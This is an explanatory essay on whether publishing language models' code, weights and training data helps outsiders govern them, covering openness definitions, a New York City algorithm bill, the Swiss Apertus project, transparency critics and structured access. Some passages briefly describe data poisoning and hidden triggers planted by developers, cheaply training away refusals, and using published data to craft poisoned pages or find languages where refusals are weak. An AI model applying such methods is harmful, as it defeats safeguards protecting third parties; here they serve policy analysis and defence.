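# Whether publishing model code and training data would make language models easier to govern

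## What developers can publish, and what it means to govern a model

A large language model is a computer system that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. A company that builds one has four things: the training text, the training code, the long list of numbers that training produced, and the service that customers use. It can publish any of these or none, and the companies with the most capable models keep the first three private.

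Some researchers, campaigners and lawmakers think outsiders could oversee these models far better if developers published the code and training data. Others reply that publication would not change the product people use, or that only inspectors, not the general public, need the material. Much of the disagreement arises because people on every side tend to say "open" or "source code" without saying which of the four things they mean.

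### From raw text to the system people use

Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the web. They then run programs to remove junk, duplicates and questions from the tests they plan to use later. The remaining text makes up most of the *training data*, a term that covers all the text and other material used to shape the model at any stage. A developer could publish the finished collection, the filtering programs, or only a list of web addresses so that others could gather the same pages. A list is less useful than a copy because pages change and disappear. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026), an ETH Zurich review of how transparency affects the security of language models, accepts such a list as open data only if outsiders could largely rebuild the collection from it.

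The next step is *pretraining*, the first and largest training stage. The model starts as a huge set of random numbers. The *training code* feeds it a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every piece that might follow. The code then computes an error, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that did follow. The error is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 6.9 if it was 0.001. The code adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this process over an enormous quantity of text. The final numbers are the *weights*. At this point a developer could publish the weights, the code with its settings, the logs, and the *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Some developers then add a middle stage on selected material such as program code, mathematics and very long documents.

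A model that has only been pretrained continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably answer questions. *Post-training* turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on sample requests with good replies, including refusals, and then on pairs of replies with the better one marked, or on tasks that a program can score. Anyone who wants to know why a model refuses one request and grants another would want to see this material, but a developer can publish the pretraining data without it. The European Open Source AI Index, a public database of model releases, scores pretraining and post-training data separately.

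Sometimes one company pretrains a model and another post-trains it. Locai Labs, a British firm, published all its post-training data for Jupiter-N-120B, but it built the model from Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, whose pretraining data Nvidia has only partly released. Developers also train on text generated by other models. Zingg and colleagues point out that this can leave an opaque component in even a completely published model.

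Users interact with a *deployed system*, which consists of the weights and everything the operator puts around them. The operator places a *system prompt* (a set of standing instructions) before every conversation, filters requests and replies, connects tools such as web search, and runs everything on serving software. All of this can be published too, but the operator can change any of it without retraining the model, and anyone who downloads the weights and runs them at home can leave out the filters.

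### Why "source code" misleads

The case for publishing models draws heavily on open-source software, where anyone can read the code and many readers find bugs. A program's source code specifies what the program does. Someone who wonders why a browser blocked a window can look for the code responsible, change it, and rebuild the browser cheaply. If the build is set up carefully, two people who build the same code get the same program, bit for bit.

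Training code specifies how the weights are made. It contains rules for discarding web pages, the size of the model, and how much to adjust the weights at each step. No line in it makes the model refuse to answer a question about poison or agree too readily with its user. Two developers could run identical training code on different data and get models that behave quite differently. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody can read as instructions. Zingg and colleagues find "no clear semantic link" between the weights and what a model does. Even running the same code on the same data again would not produce the same weights, because current training methods are not deterministic.

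The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, makes much the same contrast in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. Its example of conventional software is the Linux kernel, which people wrote, can read and can rebuild. It says that AI systems "are not programmed in the conventional sense", and that it is therefore a mistake to treat training data as their source code.

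The software comparison holds for part of the material. The programs that load data and run the training are ordinary code, and reviewers can find the usual kinds of faults in them. Researchers have found models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that came with malicious loading scripts. Reviewers can check whether such scripts are safe to run, but they learn very little from them about what the model will say.

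### Levels of release

An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, but its training data or training code is private. For most such models, both are. A *fully open model* comes with its weights, its training code and all or nearly all of its training data. The examples below follow Zingg and colleagues' October 2026 classification.

| Level | What the developer publishes | Examples |
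|---|---|---|
| Closed | No weights, data or training code | OpenAI's GPT-5 family, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4 |
| Open-weight | Weights only | Meta's Llama 4, Alibaba's Qwen 3, DeepSeek V4, Google's Gemma 4, Mistral Large 3, Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
| Partly open | Weights, with either data or training code | Zyphra's Zamba2 and Singapore's SEA-LION v1 (data); Spain's ALIA (training code) |
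| Fully open | Weights, training code and all or most of the data | Ai2's OLMo, EleutherAI's Pythia, Hugging Face's SmolLM3, Nvidia's Nemotron 3, BigCode's StarCoder2, Switzerland's Apertus 1.5 |

They found no notable developer that publishes data or training code while withholding the weights. A company that wanted outside scrutiny without giving its product away would choose that combination, so its absence matters when people talk about publication as a single step.

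A model can be at the top level even if some of its data is private. Nvidia held back part of Nemotron 3's data because it had no right to redistribute it, and a small fraction of SmolLM3's data is also private. One company's models can also be at different levels. Google keeps Gemini closed but publishes the weights of Gemma. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026), from a British industry body for open technology, records that Alibaba offers its newest Qwen generation only through its own cloud service, while the weights of the previous two generations remain available.

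The most capable models are closed. On a widely used index that combines many tests, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found closed models in the top four places at the start of September and open-weight models in the next four. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measured the gap as the number of days since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The lag is longer in some fields. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model matched the performance on cybersecurity tasks that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

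Those gaps concern models with published weights, and people can learn little about training data from the weights. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none described its training data as the Open Source Initiative requires. The public therefore cannot examine the data behind the strongest models, closed or open-weight, and evidence about the effects of publishing data has to come mostly from weaker models.

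### The dispute over what "open source AI" requires

The Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. The open-source label has legal consequences because the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its duties. Under the definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission, as they are with open-source software. To make this possible, the definition requires access to the weights, the complete code for preparing data and for training and running the system, and what it calls "data information".

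Data information has to be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the training data, including any it cannot share, and explain where the data came from and how it was selected, labelled and filtered. It must also list the publicly available data and the data that others can obtain from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get them. The initiative expects developers to share the data they are free to share and accepts a description alone for the rest.

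The Open Source Initiative gives mostly legal reasons for not requiring developers to publish all their training data. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives examples such as patients who agree to the use of their records in medical AI but not to their publication, and European copyright law, which permits training on protected works but gives no right to redistribute them. The initiative thinks that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

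Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, put the main objection on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software nonprofit. Kühn argued that a system should not be called open source if the public lacks the training sets needed to reproduce the process that made it. Kühn also accused the Open Source Initiative of fitting its definition to existing systems, but acknowledged being unsure whether the training sets must all be public and freely licensed. A year later FOSS Force (2025), a news site on free software, still listed the lack of a training data requirement first among critics' complaints.

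The two sides had already argued about this in a 2024 thread on the initiative's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. Supporters of a data requirement argued that auditors can only search datasets they can obtain, and pointed to a project that had found questions from well-known tests in open datasets. Stefano Maffulli, the initiative's executive director, answered that nobody retrains OLMo or Pythia just to check them, and that retraining would not produce an identical system anyway. A critic replied that the result should still match statistically, and that people need the ability to retrain whether or not they use it today. Maffulli also raised a harder case, the Pile, which is the dataset behind Pythia. Its host stopped distributing it after a copyright complaint, which raises the question of whether Pythia then stopped being open source.

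For oversight, the critics seem right that nobody can fully check a developer's description of its training data without the data itself. The description may well be enough to show which kinds of sources the developer used and how it filtered them, but it cannot show whether the data includes a particular document.

The definition also requires a permissive licence, which oversight hardly needs. StarCoder2 counts as fully open in the table above, but the initiative's volunteers judged that it would probably pass only if its legal terms changed. A restriction on use matters to someone who wants to build a product, but it doesn't hide anything from an auditor.

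Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024), in *Rethinking open source generative AI*, proposed grading openness on several dimensions instead of giving a single verdict. They scored more than 45 systems on 14 dimensions, including training data, licences and documentation, and found that many models described by their developers as open source were open-weight at best. They call this mislabelling "open-washing". Maffulli rejects such grading, arguing that companies that fall short will use any intermediate grade to claim the open-source label. His concern about the label is fair, but for overseeing a model, a list of what is and isn't available is more useful than a pass or a fail, because different questions need different material.

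The definition has not settled what counts as open-source AI. OpenUK, whose chief executive, Amanda Brock, criticises the definition, counted 25 organisations and 170 individuals among its endorsers, few of them model developers. The G7's digital ministers said in 2026 that the meaning of open-weight and open-source AI "remains disputed". The Open Source Initiative's post *Open Source AI Salons* (November 2026) reports that the initiative has hosted the first of a series of meetings on the definition's future.

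### What makes a model governable

A model is *governable* when outsiders can find out how it behaves and why, hold someone responsible for that behaviour, and get it changed. Later sections assess publication's effect on each ability separately, because a release can provide one without helping with the others.

Suppose a pharmacist notices that a chatbot plays down the danger of combining two drugs. Anyone with access to the chatbot can investigate how often this happens by asking it many questions. Finding the cause is harder, because it might be outdated web pages in the pretraining data, a tendency to reassure users that came from post-training, or a sentence in the system prompt, and confirming each would require different material.

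Holding someone responsible requires an identifiable person or company, and a court, regulator or customer with the standing to demand an answer. Zingg and colleagues expect published training code and data to help by showing who supplied a faulty component or dataset. Publication would help much less in another case they describe, where a developer deliberately uses *data poisoning*, planting material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves. The developer could say that the pages were already poisoned when it collected them, and outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise.

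Changing a model's behaviour depends on who controls the deployed system. In *What should open source AI aspire to be?*, a talk for the Open Source Initiative, Baack and Odrozek argue that open datasets make a developer's choices "visible and contestable". Publication alone can make those choices visible, but people can contest them effectively only if someone has to listen. The same talk quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on who decides ChatGPT's moral framework: "the person who can overrule these decisions is me."

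Once a model's weights are public, the pharmacist's hospital could download the model and train its own copy to give better warnings, without asking the developer. But neither the hospital nor the developer could correct the copies that other people have already downloaded.

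## The case for publishing code and training data

The belief that public code is better code comes from open-source software. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (Raymond, 1997) drew lessons from the history of Linux, the best known of which is "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." In the paper's longer wording, a large enough group of testers and co-developers will quickly identify almost every problem, and someone will find the fix obvious. The rule therefore covers fixing bugs as well as finding them. It assumes that readers can recognise a fault and that someone can then change the code.

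### The New York City bill

In August 2017 James Vacca, chair of the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill that applied this idea to local government. Vacca's interest began with a Bronx police precinct that could not adequately explain the "criteria and formula" behind its staffing, according to Powles's *New York City's Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (2017), an article in The New Yorker. The bill, about a hundred words long, would have required agencies to publish the source code of automated systems they used to police people, impose penalties or allocate services. Agencies would also have had to run the systems on data submitted by the public and return the results, so that people could test a system without reading its code.

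The New York Civil Liberties Union argued in its *Testimony before NYC Council Committee on Technology* (2017) that programmers make mistakes and judgement calls at every step, and that officials who do not understand a system must either ignore it or follow it blindly. In Colorado, programmers made more than 900 errors when they turned the rules for public benefits into code, and the system wrongly denied health coverage to pregnant women and cancer patients. A reader could have caught such errors by comparing the code with the rules.

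The testimony also described faults that came from data. Oakland's police decided against a crime-prediction program after a study found that it would have sent officers disproportionately to poorer, minority neighbourhoods. Source code alone would probably not have exposed that problem. At the hearing, three researchers from Cornell Tech proposed a compromise that involved less than full disclosure of the code and more attention to the data.

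City officials doubted that the bill was workable and warned that published code would help people attack or game the systems. Technology companies objected to revealing code they owned. In *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)*, Hidalgo (2017) replied on behalf of the civic technology group BetaNYC that trade secrets should never prevent city government from being accountable. The mayor's office sided with the companies, and a spokeswoman told Powles that publishing a contractor's code would break the city's agreement and stop other companies from working with the city.

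According to Richardson's *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), one later draft of the bill would have made the mayor publish a list of the systems that agencies used, but on 7 December the committee removed every disclosure requirement. Four days later the council passed the rest by 47 votes to 0, and it became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature. The final text, New York City Council's *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies* (2017), only created a task force to make recommendations. It did not require anyone to follow them or to disclose proprietary information.

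In April 2019, eleven months after the mayor appointed the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, its chairs admitted that it had not agreed on a definition of an automated decision system or reviewed any that the city used. The task force's report (2019) later recommended a central body to guide agencies. In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force*, one member, Meredith Whittaker, accused the city of stonewalling requests for basic information, while City Hall said the report reflected "overwhelming consensus".

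The city has since moved towards describing its systems. A later law requires agencies to report each year on the tools they use, and NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools from 19 agencies. According to one entry, the children's services agency ranks its investigations by predicted risk of severe harm, so that reviewers can choose about 3,000 of some 50,000 for an extra check. The entry also lists which years of closed cases the agency used to train the tool. In November 2025 the council voted for a new office to assess such tools, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025).

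New York's source-code requirement never took effect, so the episode provides no evidence on whether publication would have exposed faults. It does show how easily vendors can defeat a disclosure requirement by claiming secrecy, since the city gave way even though it is the largest customer many of them will ever have.

### What publication could do for language models

Vacca's bill covered only source code. Advocates of open language models also want the training data published, because people can learn very little from the code about how a model will behave. They make several claims in favor of publication, and some could be true even if others are false.

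The broadest claim is that people should trust a model only on evidence that outsiders can check. Ai2, the American nonprofit that develops OLMo, makes this claim in *Who gets to understand AI?* (July 2026). It argues that researchers need the data, code, checkpoints, test results and training process, as well as the model's outputs, to reproduce results, investigate behaviour and assess a developer's statements about safety. In *More than open*, Ai2 calls access to pretraining data "a must have for understanding model behavior" and argues that published weights alone are not enough.

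Some benefits of publication require only the model's weights. *Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023) recalls that OpenAI withdrew its Codex model at three days' notice, which undermined the reproducibility of at least 100 research papers. If researchers had been able to download the weights, they could have kept using the model. Other checks require the training data. If a developer reports that its model scored 90% on a medical exam, anyone with the weights can repeat the exam to check the score, but only someone with the training data can search it for the exam questions, which the model might have memorised.

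Ai2 argues that publishing a model's code and training data would help outsiders learn how the model behaves and why. Whether it would depends mainly on whether outsiders can learn things about the model's behaviour from the code and data that they cannot learn by testing it. Ai2 cites outside studies that used OLMo's data and checkpoints, on subjects including clinical bias and drug names.

A narrower claim is that outsiders could trace a fault to a data source or a stage of training. For the chatbot that plays down the danger of combining two drugs, an investigator with the checkpoints could put the same questions to each one in order. If the fault is missing at the end of pretraining and appears after the developer trained the model on people's preferred answers, the preference data is the most likely cause. To test this, the investigator would need to search that data for replies that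 reassure too readily, remove them, run that stage again with the published code, and see whether the fault disappears.

When the Swiss model Apertus gets worse at something, its developers similarly compare the versions from successive post-training stages to find where the change came in. Their technical report on version 1.5, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), says that checkpoints also let researchers study when an unsafe behaviour forms.

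Tracing a fault to its source in the training data would help in governing a model, because it would explain the fault and show the developer what to fix. It works only if the cause is small enough to find. A habit of reassurance might come from a few hundred bad examples, but it might also come from a slight tendency across millions of web pages, in which case removing any one source would change almost nothing. The Apertus team has searched its post-training data for the origin of one fault and did not find it.

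Writers, artists and people whose personal details are online want the data published for a different reason. Even if they never use the model, they want to know whether the developer used their work or details. Blankvoort (2025), in a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, argues that open data lets outsiders see exactly what a developer trained on and check it for copyright violations, and cites the audit of LAION-5B, a public collection of images, as a case where this worked. Liesenfeld and colleagues argue that secrecy lets companies hide privacy problems, doubtful copyright and exploitative working conditions.

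Publishing code and training data would mainly help people hold a developer responsible. For example, a novelist who finds their whole book in the training data can take proof of its use to court, though the law must also prohibit that use. Failing to find the book is only weak evidence that it wasn't used if the developer withheld some data, as Nvidia did with part of the data for Nemotron 3.

The prospect of such discoveries might also deter misconduct. Suppose a developer could save $10 million by training on pirated books but would have to pay $50 million if caught. The gamble is worthwhile only if the chance of being caught is below one in five. Publishing the training data would raise that chance, although the size of the penalty would still depend on courts and regulators. Blankvoort extends the idea to training code, which outsiders could check for signs that the developer built in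 censorship or stole from a competitor. They would notice a filter that throws out pages on a banned topic, but would miss refusals the model learned from examples in post-training unless those examples were public too.

Deterrence is another way of holding developers responsible, and it would work before any harm occurs, but only if developers cannot opt out of publishing. Liesenfeld and colleagues observe that the threat of regulation gives companies a strong incentive to keep their systems proprietary to avoid scrutiny. A developer with pirated books in its data can decline to publish, so voluntary openness puts the least pressure on the companies with the most to hide. Deterrence therefore requires a legal duty to publish and a way to check that the published data is what the developer used.

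### Apertus and its charter

Apertus is the fullest attempt so far to put these arguments into practice. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL lead the project with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. Xu and colleagues distinguish five kinds of openness: weights, data, code, recipes and values.

The project publishes the weights of two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with checkpoints from pretraining and each post-training stage. Users must accept a use policy before downloading them. The project lists every dataset with its version and licence, and releases the ones it built itself. People must get the rest from the original providers, and many openly licensed image collections are only lists of web addresses. The code covers data preparation, training and testing. The recipes consist of the settings, the order of steps and the experiments behind those choices.

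The last kind, values, is a public charter stating the principles the model should follow. The Decoder's *Swiss AI Initiative introduces Apertus as a fully open language model* traces these principles to Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. A charter helps outsiders tell whether a behavior, such as declining to take sides in a referendum, is a fault or something the developers intended.

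Developers of closed models can also publish their principles, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The Apertus team has also published how it trained a model on its own principles. First, the model answers a prompt. A second model reads the answer alongside the charter and writes advice on following it more closely. The training code then calculates how probable each piece of the original answer would be if the first model had seen that advice, and adjusts that model's weights so that it gives similar probabilities without the advice. The team used 8,354 prompts on sensitive subjects for this stage.

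The published recipe also shows where training departed from the plan. Only the smaller Apertus 1.5 model went through the charter stage. The team dropped that stage for the larger model because it seemed to damage the model's mathematics, but found after the release that mismatched settings had caused the problem. Someone who read only the charter would probably assume that it had shaped both models. The judge that interpreted the Swiss principles during training was a version of Alibaba's Qwen, a model from outside the project.

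Apertus also best illustrates the claim that people could retrain a model whose values they reject. Xu and colleagues write that a deployer who disagrees with a principle "can see what to change, and retrain". Retraining the smaller model looks affordable, at least for an organisation with some technical staff. The charter stage took two hours on 128 specialised chips. A school authority or hospital group that wanted different principles could rewrite the charter and repeat that stage without paying for pretraining again.

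Much of the ability to change a model's behaviour comes from having its weights, as it would for the pharmacist's hospital. The recipe and charter save effort by showing which stage to change and how. Retraining would let people change behaviour only in a system they control. The case therefore depends most on the premise that people who object to a model's values can run their own version and get others to use it. A parent who dislikes how a school's chatbot answers questions about religion would still have to convince the school to use a different version.

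Even the Apertus team keeps part of its safety testing private. Before each release, its staff test by hand whether a model could help someone build weapons or abuse children, using versions with the refusals removed. They do not publish the detailed test criteria because these could help an attacker, but they give outside evaluators early access to the models and offer the review report on request.

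## The case that publication leaves deployed behaviour unchanged

Critics of publication argue that it usually teaches outsiders how a developer built a system while the operator goes on running it as before. A parent could read everything the Apertus team has published and still have no say over how a school's chatbot answers questions. Much of this argument predates ChatGPT. Legal scholars and computer scientists made it about software that approved loans, picked tax returns for audit and decided visa applications.

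### Source code and its limits

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) sets out a thorough early version of this case. It disputes the view, which it describes as dominant among legal scholars, that transparency would make automated decisions accountable. It argues that disclosing a system's source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that its decisions are fair.

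Disclosure is insufficient partly because people are bad at predicting a program's behaviour from its code. One example is Heartbleed, a security flaw in widely used encryption software. Anyone could read the code, and the flaw came from a common programming error, but it passed open-source review and went unnoticed for two years. Commercial tools designed to catch that type of error also missed it, because this instance had a slightly unfamiliar structure. Heartbleed is some evidence against Raymond's rule that bugs are easy to find when enough people look at the code, and it may not be exceptional. Zingg and colleagues cite a comparison of open and closed software that found no significant difference in the number or severity of security flaws.

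Code reveals even less about a system that learns its rule from data, so advocates of open language models ask for the data too. But some objections in *Accountable Algorithms* would apply even if a developer published everything.

Published code may not expose fraud or error when a program's output depends on chance. The United States gives out some visas by lottery. Suppose the program assigns each applicant a random number and the lowest numbers win. A corrupt official could run the program a thousand times and keep the run in which a friend won. Anyone who later checked the published code, the list of applicants and the winners would find nothing wrong, because the program could have produced any set of winners. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random. If one told a patient that two drugs were safe together, an investigator running the published model might never get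 that answer again, and would need a record of the conversation to prove that the chatbot gave it.

Operators also keep changing systems such as search engines and spam filters, so a disclosed rule can be out of date before anyone has analysed it. People who know the rule can still wonder whether the operator applied it to them. And some rules stop working once people know them. If the US tax authority published the signs it looks for in a fraudulent return, tax cheats would avoid them.

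Kroll and colleagues call disclosure unnecessary because cryptography can provide some assurance without it. Before a lottery, for instance, an agency could compute a short string of characters from the file containing its rule and publish the string. The string reveals nothing about the rule, but the agency cannot later produce a different rule that matches it. A court could demand the file, repeat the calculation and confirm that the agency had not changed the rule. Other techniques can show that the agency applied that rule to a particular applicant while keeping the rule secret.

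These methods prove that a rule is applied consistently, but the rule itself can still be bad, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that bias often comes from broader social processes rather than the code, so technical constraints cannot guarantee that a system is unbiased. The limitation is just as serious for a chatbot, because a company could prove that it gives every customer the same model even if that model plays down the dangerous drug combination.

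Kroll and colleagues call transparency helpful in many cases. They prefer testing by people who can see the code, because such testers can work out which inputs are most likely to expose a fault. They also point out that using a system nobody can interpret is itself a decision. *The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argues that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. On this view, a company cannot escape responsibility by saying that its model cannot be understood.

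Campaigners for open government have partly moved in the same direction. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*, transparency efforts have shifted away from disclosing source code and data, partly because earlier attempts fell short. New York's move from a source-code bill to an annual list of tools fits that pattern.

### Seeing a system without power over it

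Kroll and colleagues were mainly concerned with what people can learn from disclosure. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford added an objection about power in their 2018 article *Seeing without Knowing*. As *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) summarises it, the ideal of transparency wrongly equates seeing a system with knowing it and assumes that the system will stay the same while it is inspected. It also assumes that people who can see a system have power over it, when they are often subject to it.

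*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (2023) argues that information about language models loses its purpose if it has no effect on what people are trying to achieve, and that it may give them a false sense of power. Companies can also use disclosure to shift responsibility onto users, many of whom lack the training to understand it.

What publication achieves, then, depends largely on who can use the information. *Transparent to whom* concludes that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), a study of the system Canada uses to sort visa applications, observes that official transparency tends to suit auditors, regulators and technical experts, and often fails the people affected by the decisions. Those people compare experiences and form their own theories of how the system works. A refused applicant needs to know why they were refused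 and how to appeal, and would learn neither from a general description of the software.

*Transparency Won't Be Enough for AI Accountability* (Meehan, 2023) draws on the record of older disclosure laws on securities, hazardous chemicals, car safety and food. Meehan argues that governments like such laws because they leave it to the public and the market to punish offenders. But people often don't know what information they want, or can't interpret what they get, and Meehan calls the link between transparency and accountability "tenuous". Meehan therefore wants a funded agency that arranges independent audits and can fine both companies and their leaders. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this pessimism. It cites a study of 18 disclosure policies which found that public disclosures were frequently ineffective, and sometimes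 counterproductive, because of poor information and loopholes.

*Why Algorithms Remain Unjust* (2024) takes the argument furthest. It holds that people who appeal against an algorithm's decision depend on companies' goodwill and state oversight, so transparency can have no real impact until the state imposes enforceable rules. Without such rules, even if the pharmacist traced the chatbot's false reassurance to its post-training data, the company could acknowledge the finding and change nothing.

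### What a dataset leaves unexplained

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) raises these doubts about training data, arguing that people who know what is in a dataset still know little about why the developer included it or how to contest the choice.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run programs called crawlers that collect web pages for training. Outsiders do not know how these crawlers find new pages or which pages they collect first. Research has found that the way a crawler finds and orders pages can favour older, well-linked, English-language pages from institutions. Someone reading the finished dataset might notice many university and government pages, but could not tell whether the developer wanted them or the crawler reached them first.

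Documentation often doesn't help, because developers write it after the work is done. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed dataset creators and found the work messy. Orr says the documentation then presents a series of improvised decisions as an orderly sequence of steps, and readers no longer see where someone could have chosen differently.

Orr mainly criticises the general summaries that companies publish to comply with the law, but doubts that more detailed summaries of the same kind would do much better. The criticism applies less to a release like Apertus, which includes the filtering code and the experiments behind the team's choices. A reader could learn from such material that a team tried two filters and kept the one that gave better test scores, but might still not learn why the team chose those tests or whom it consulted.

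Baack and Odrozek are more hopeful about open datasets, which they think let people contest a developer's choices. They seem partly right, since speakers of a minority language could show that a filter throws out most pages in their language even if they didn't know why an engineer chose it. Getting the developer to change the filter is harder. Odrozek favours community governance modelled on Wikipedia's, where contributors have a stronger incentive to uphold standards because they see themselves as part of a public mission. People who only download a company's dataset have no such role in running it.

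### Patching and recall

Advocates of open language models often cite the security of open-source software. Zingg and colleagues reply that the two differ in four ways: a model's training is expensive to repeat, developers cannot easily patch a model, faults often harm people other than those running the model, and the weights and data are hard to interpret.

Almost nobody can afford to retrain a large language model, and a second run would not reproduce the weights anyway. An auditor who approves the published data and code therefore cannot be certain that the developer used them to train the model, although researchers are working on ways to prove it. The auditor may also miss a fault because models are hard to interpret. This difficulty hampers attackers too, since they cannot predict exactly how the material they plant will affect the model.

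When someone finds a serious fault in ordinary software, the developer can usually fix it by changing a few lines of code and deliver the fix through app stores and automatic updates. A language model contains no such lines. The developer can train it further on examples of the right behaviour, or try to make it unlearn the wrong behaviour, but Zingg and colleagues report that these methods are unreliable and sometimes only conceal the fault. To be certain of removing it, the developer would have to retrain the model from scratch, which is too expensive to do for every flaw. Even the retrained model could produce harmful text, because language models compose answers that appear nowhere in their training data.

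Developers also lack a good way to deliver fixes to models that people have already downloaded. Users can run these models offline and may never hear of an update. Some have trained their copies further, and an update might not work with those copies or might break the products that depend on them.

The operator of a hosted service can't reliably repair the weights either, but it can block dangerous answers with an output filter, monitor what people ask, limit how often they ask, or close their accounts. A developer that publishes its weights can still do all this on its own service. It can offer the filter to people who run the model themselves, but it can't make them use it.

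This matters most when a fault endangers people who never use the model. A security flaw in ordinary software mostly threatens whoever runs the program, so users have a selfish reason to install the fix, and every installation leaves attackers with one fewer target. If a model will explain how to make a biological weapon when someone phrases the request cleverly, the people in danger are the weapon's potential victims, and the attacker, who wants the flaw, will keep the old version. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 9,999 of them install a perfect fix. That would remove nearly all the danger from a flaw that let criminals break into users' computers, but it might remove none of the danger from the weapons flaw, because the one remaining copy could belong to the attacker.

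The developer can take the weights off its website, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. They can keep running and sharing those copies on computers the developer cannot monitor. Attackers can also train away a model's refusals at little cost. Zingg and colleagues conclude that developers must assume attackers will tamper with a model and test it accordingly before release, as the Apertus team does when it tests versions without refusals. Zingg and colleagues also describe filtering hazardous material out of the training data as one of the few safeguards that remain robust after release.

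Publishing a model's weights prevents its developer from recalling it. A developer that published only its data and code could still withdraw its model, though no notable developer has published only those. Data and code can still help attackers. Models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages that are rare in their training data, and an attacker with the data could look up which languages those are. Someone who knows how a developer filters its data may be able to write poisoned pages that pass the filter. Defenders can use the same information, for example to add safety training in the rare languages. Zingg and colleagues nevertheless think that greater openness currently favours people trying to get round a model's safeguards, because repairs are expensive and the vulnerable version stays in circulation.

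The argument about third parties is strongest for deliberate misuse and much weaker for ordinary faults. If a hospital's chatbot plays down a drug interaction, the hospital wants a fix, and its patients benefit as soon as it installs one. Even an imperfect fix helps when nobody is trying to undo it. Such faults might be easier to correct in a published model than in a closed one, because the hospital would not have to wait for the developer.

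### What the critics concede

Zingg and colleagues accept that publication is useful for oversight. Regulators could read the training code to check whether a developer had followed the law and taken care to remove hazardous material, and investigators could respond faster after an incident. They add that a malicious developer of a closed model can escape detection by avoiding obviously harmful outputs and passing any safety evaluations or audits that the law requires, whereas the developer of a fully open model must also hide its misconduct from anyone who inspects the data, code and weights. However, the EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for open-source models, which may therefore receive less official scrutiny.

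Publishing one model can also affect others. Researchers learned much of what they know about language models' vulnerabilities from open-weight models, and they have applied it to closed ones. Even if a release doesn't change the published system, the findings from studying it could lead another company to change its own.

Zingg and colleagues are more doubtful about deterrence. They acknowledge the argument that even a slightly higher risk of detection could discourage misconduct, but question how much difference this makes when outsiders can detect very little, and worry that openness will give users a false sense of security. The deterrent effect probably depends on the offence. Anyone can find pirated books in published training data with a text search, but a hidden trigger planted by the developer is much more likely to go undetected. Even then, a small rise in the risk of detection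 can deter the developer if penalties are large enough.

The objection about power allows a similar reply. Shen and colleagues stress the gap between disclosure and changes in what developers do, but they also call disclosure a necessary first step in protecting personal information. People who don't know that a developer trained on their medical records are unlikely to invoke privacy law against that developer. *How Platform-User Power Relations Shape Algorithmic Accountability* (2022), a study of instant loan apps in India, cites audits that influenced companies to change their systems. It adds that the success of audits also depends on an alert public, supportive laws, a watchful press and responsive companies. *SoK* (2023), a review of transparency technologies, repeats the criticism that little evidence supports transparency as a means of accountability, but notes that transparency can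 help people bypass corrupt official audits.

Ananny and Crawford's objection therefore counts against relying on disclosure alone. A court or regulator with the power to change a system still needs information to act on, although a developer could supply it privately.

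## The case for giving access to inspectors instead of the public

Supporters of *structured access* think developers should give chosen inspectors or researchers access to a model's internals or records without publishing them. They agree with advocates of publication that outsiders can't oversee a model well just by asking it questions, but they share the critics' worry that nobody can recall a model once it is published.

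### Why inspectors need to look inside

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made an early and detailed case for this approach in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They thought open-source release had done more good than harm for most software, but expected that some AI models would soon be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first. They therefore looked for safer ways to get outside evaluation, wider control over AI and the other benefits people expect from openness. They suggested releasing models in stages and giving researchers and auditors the access their work required, but acknowledged that these methods also had shortcomings.

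At the time, they judged that models were arguably not yet capable enough to pose the most extreme risks. That judgement is now out of date. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

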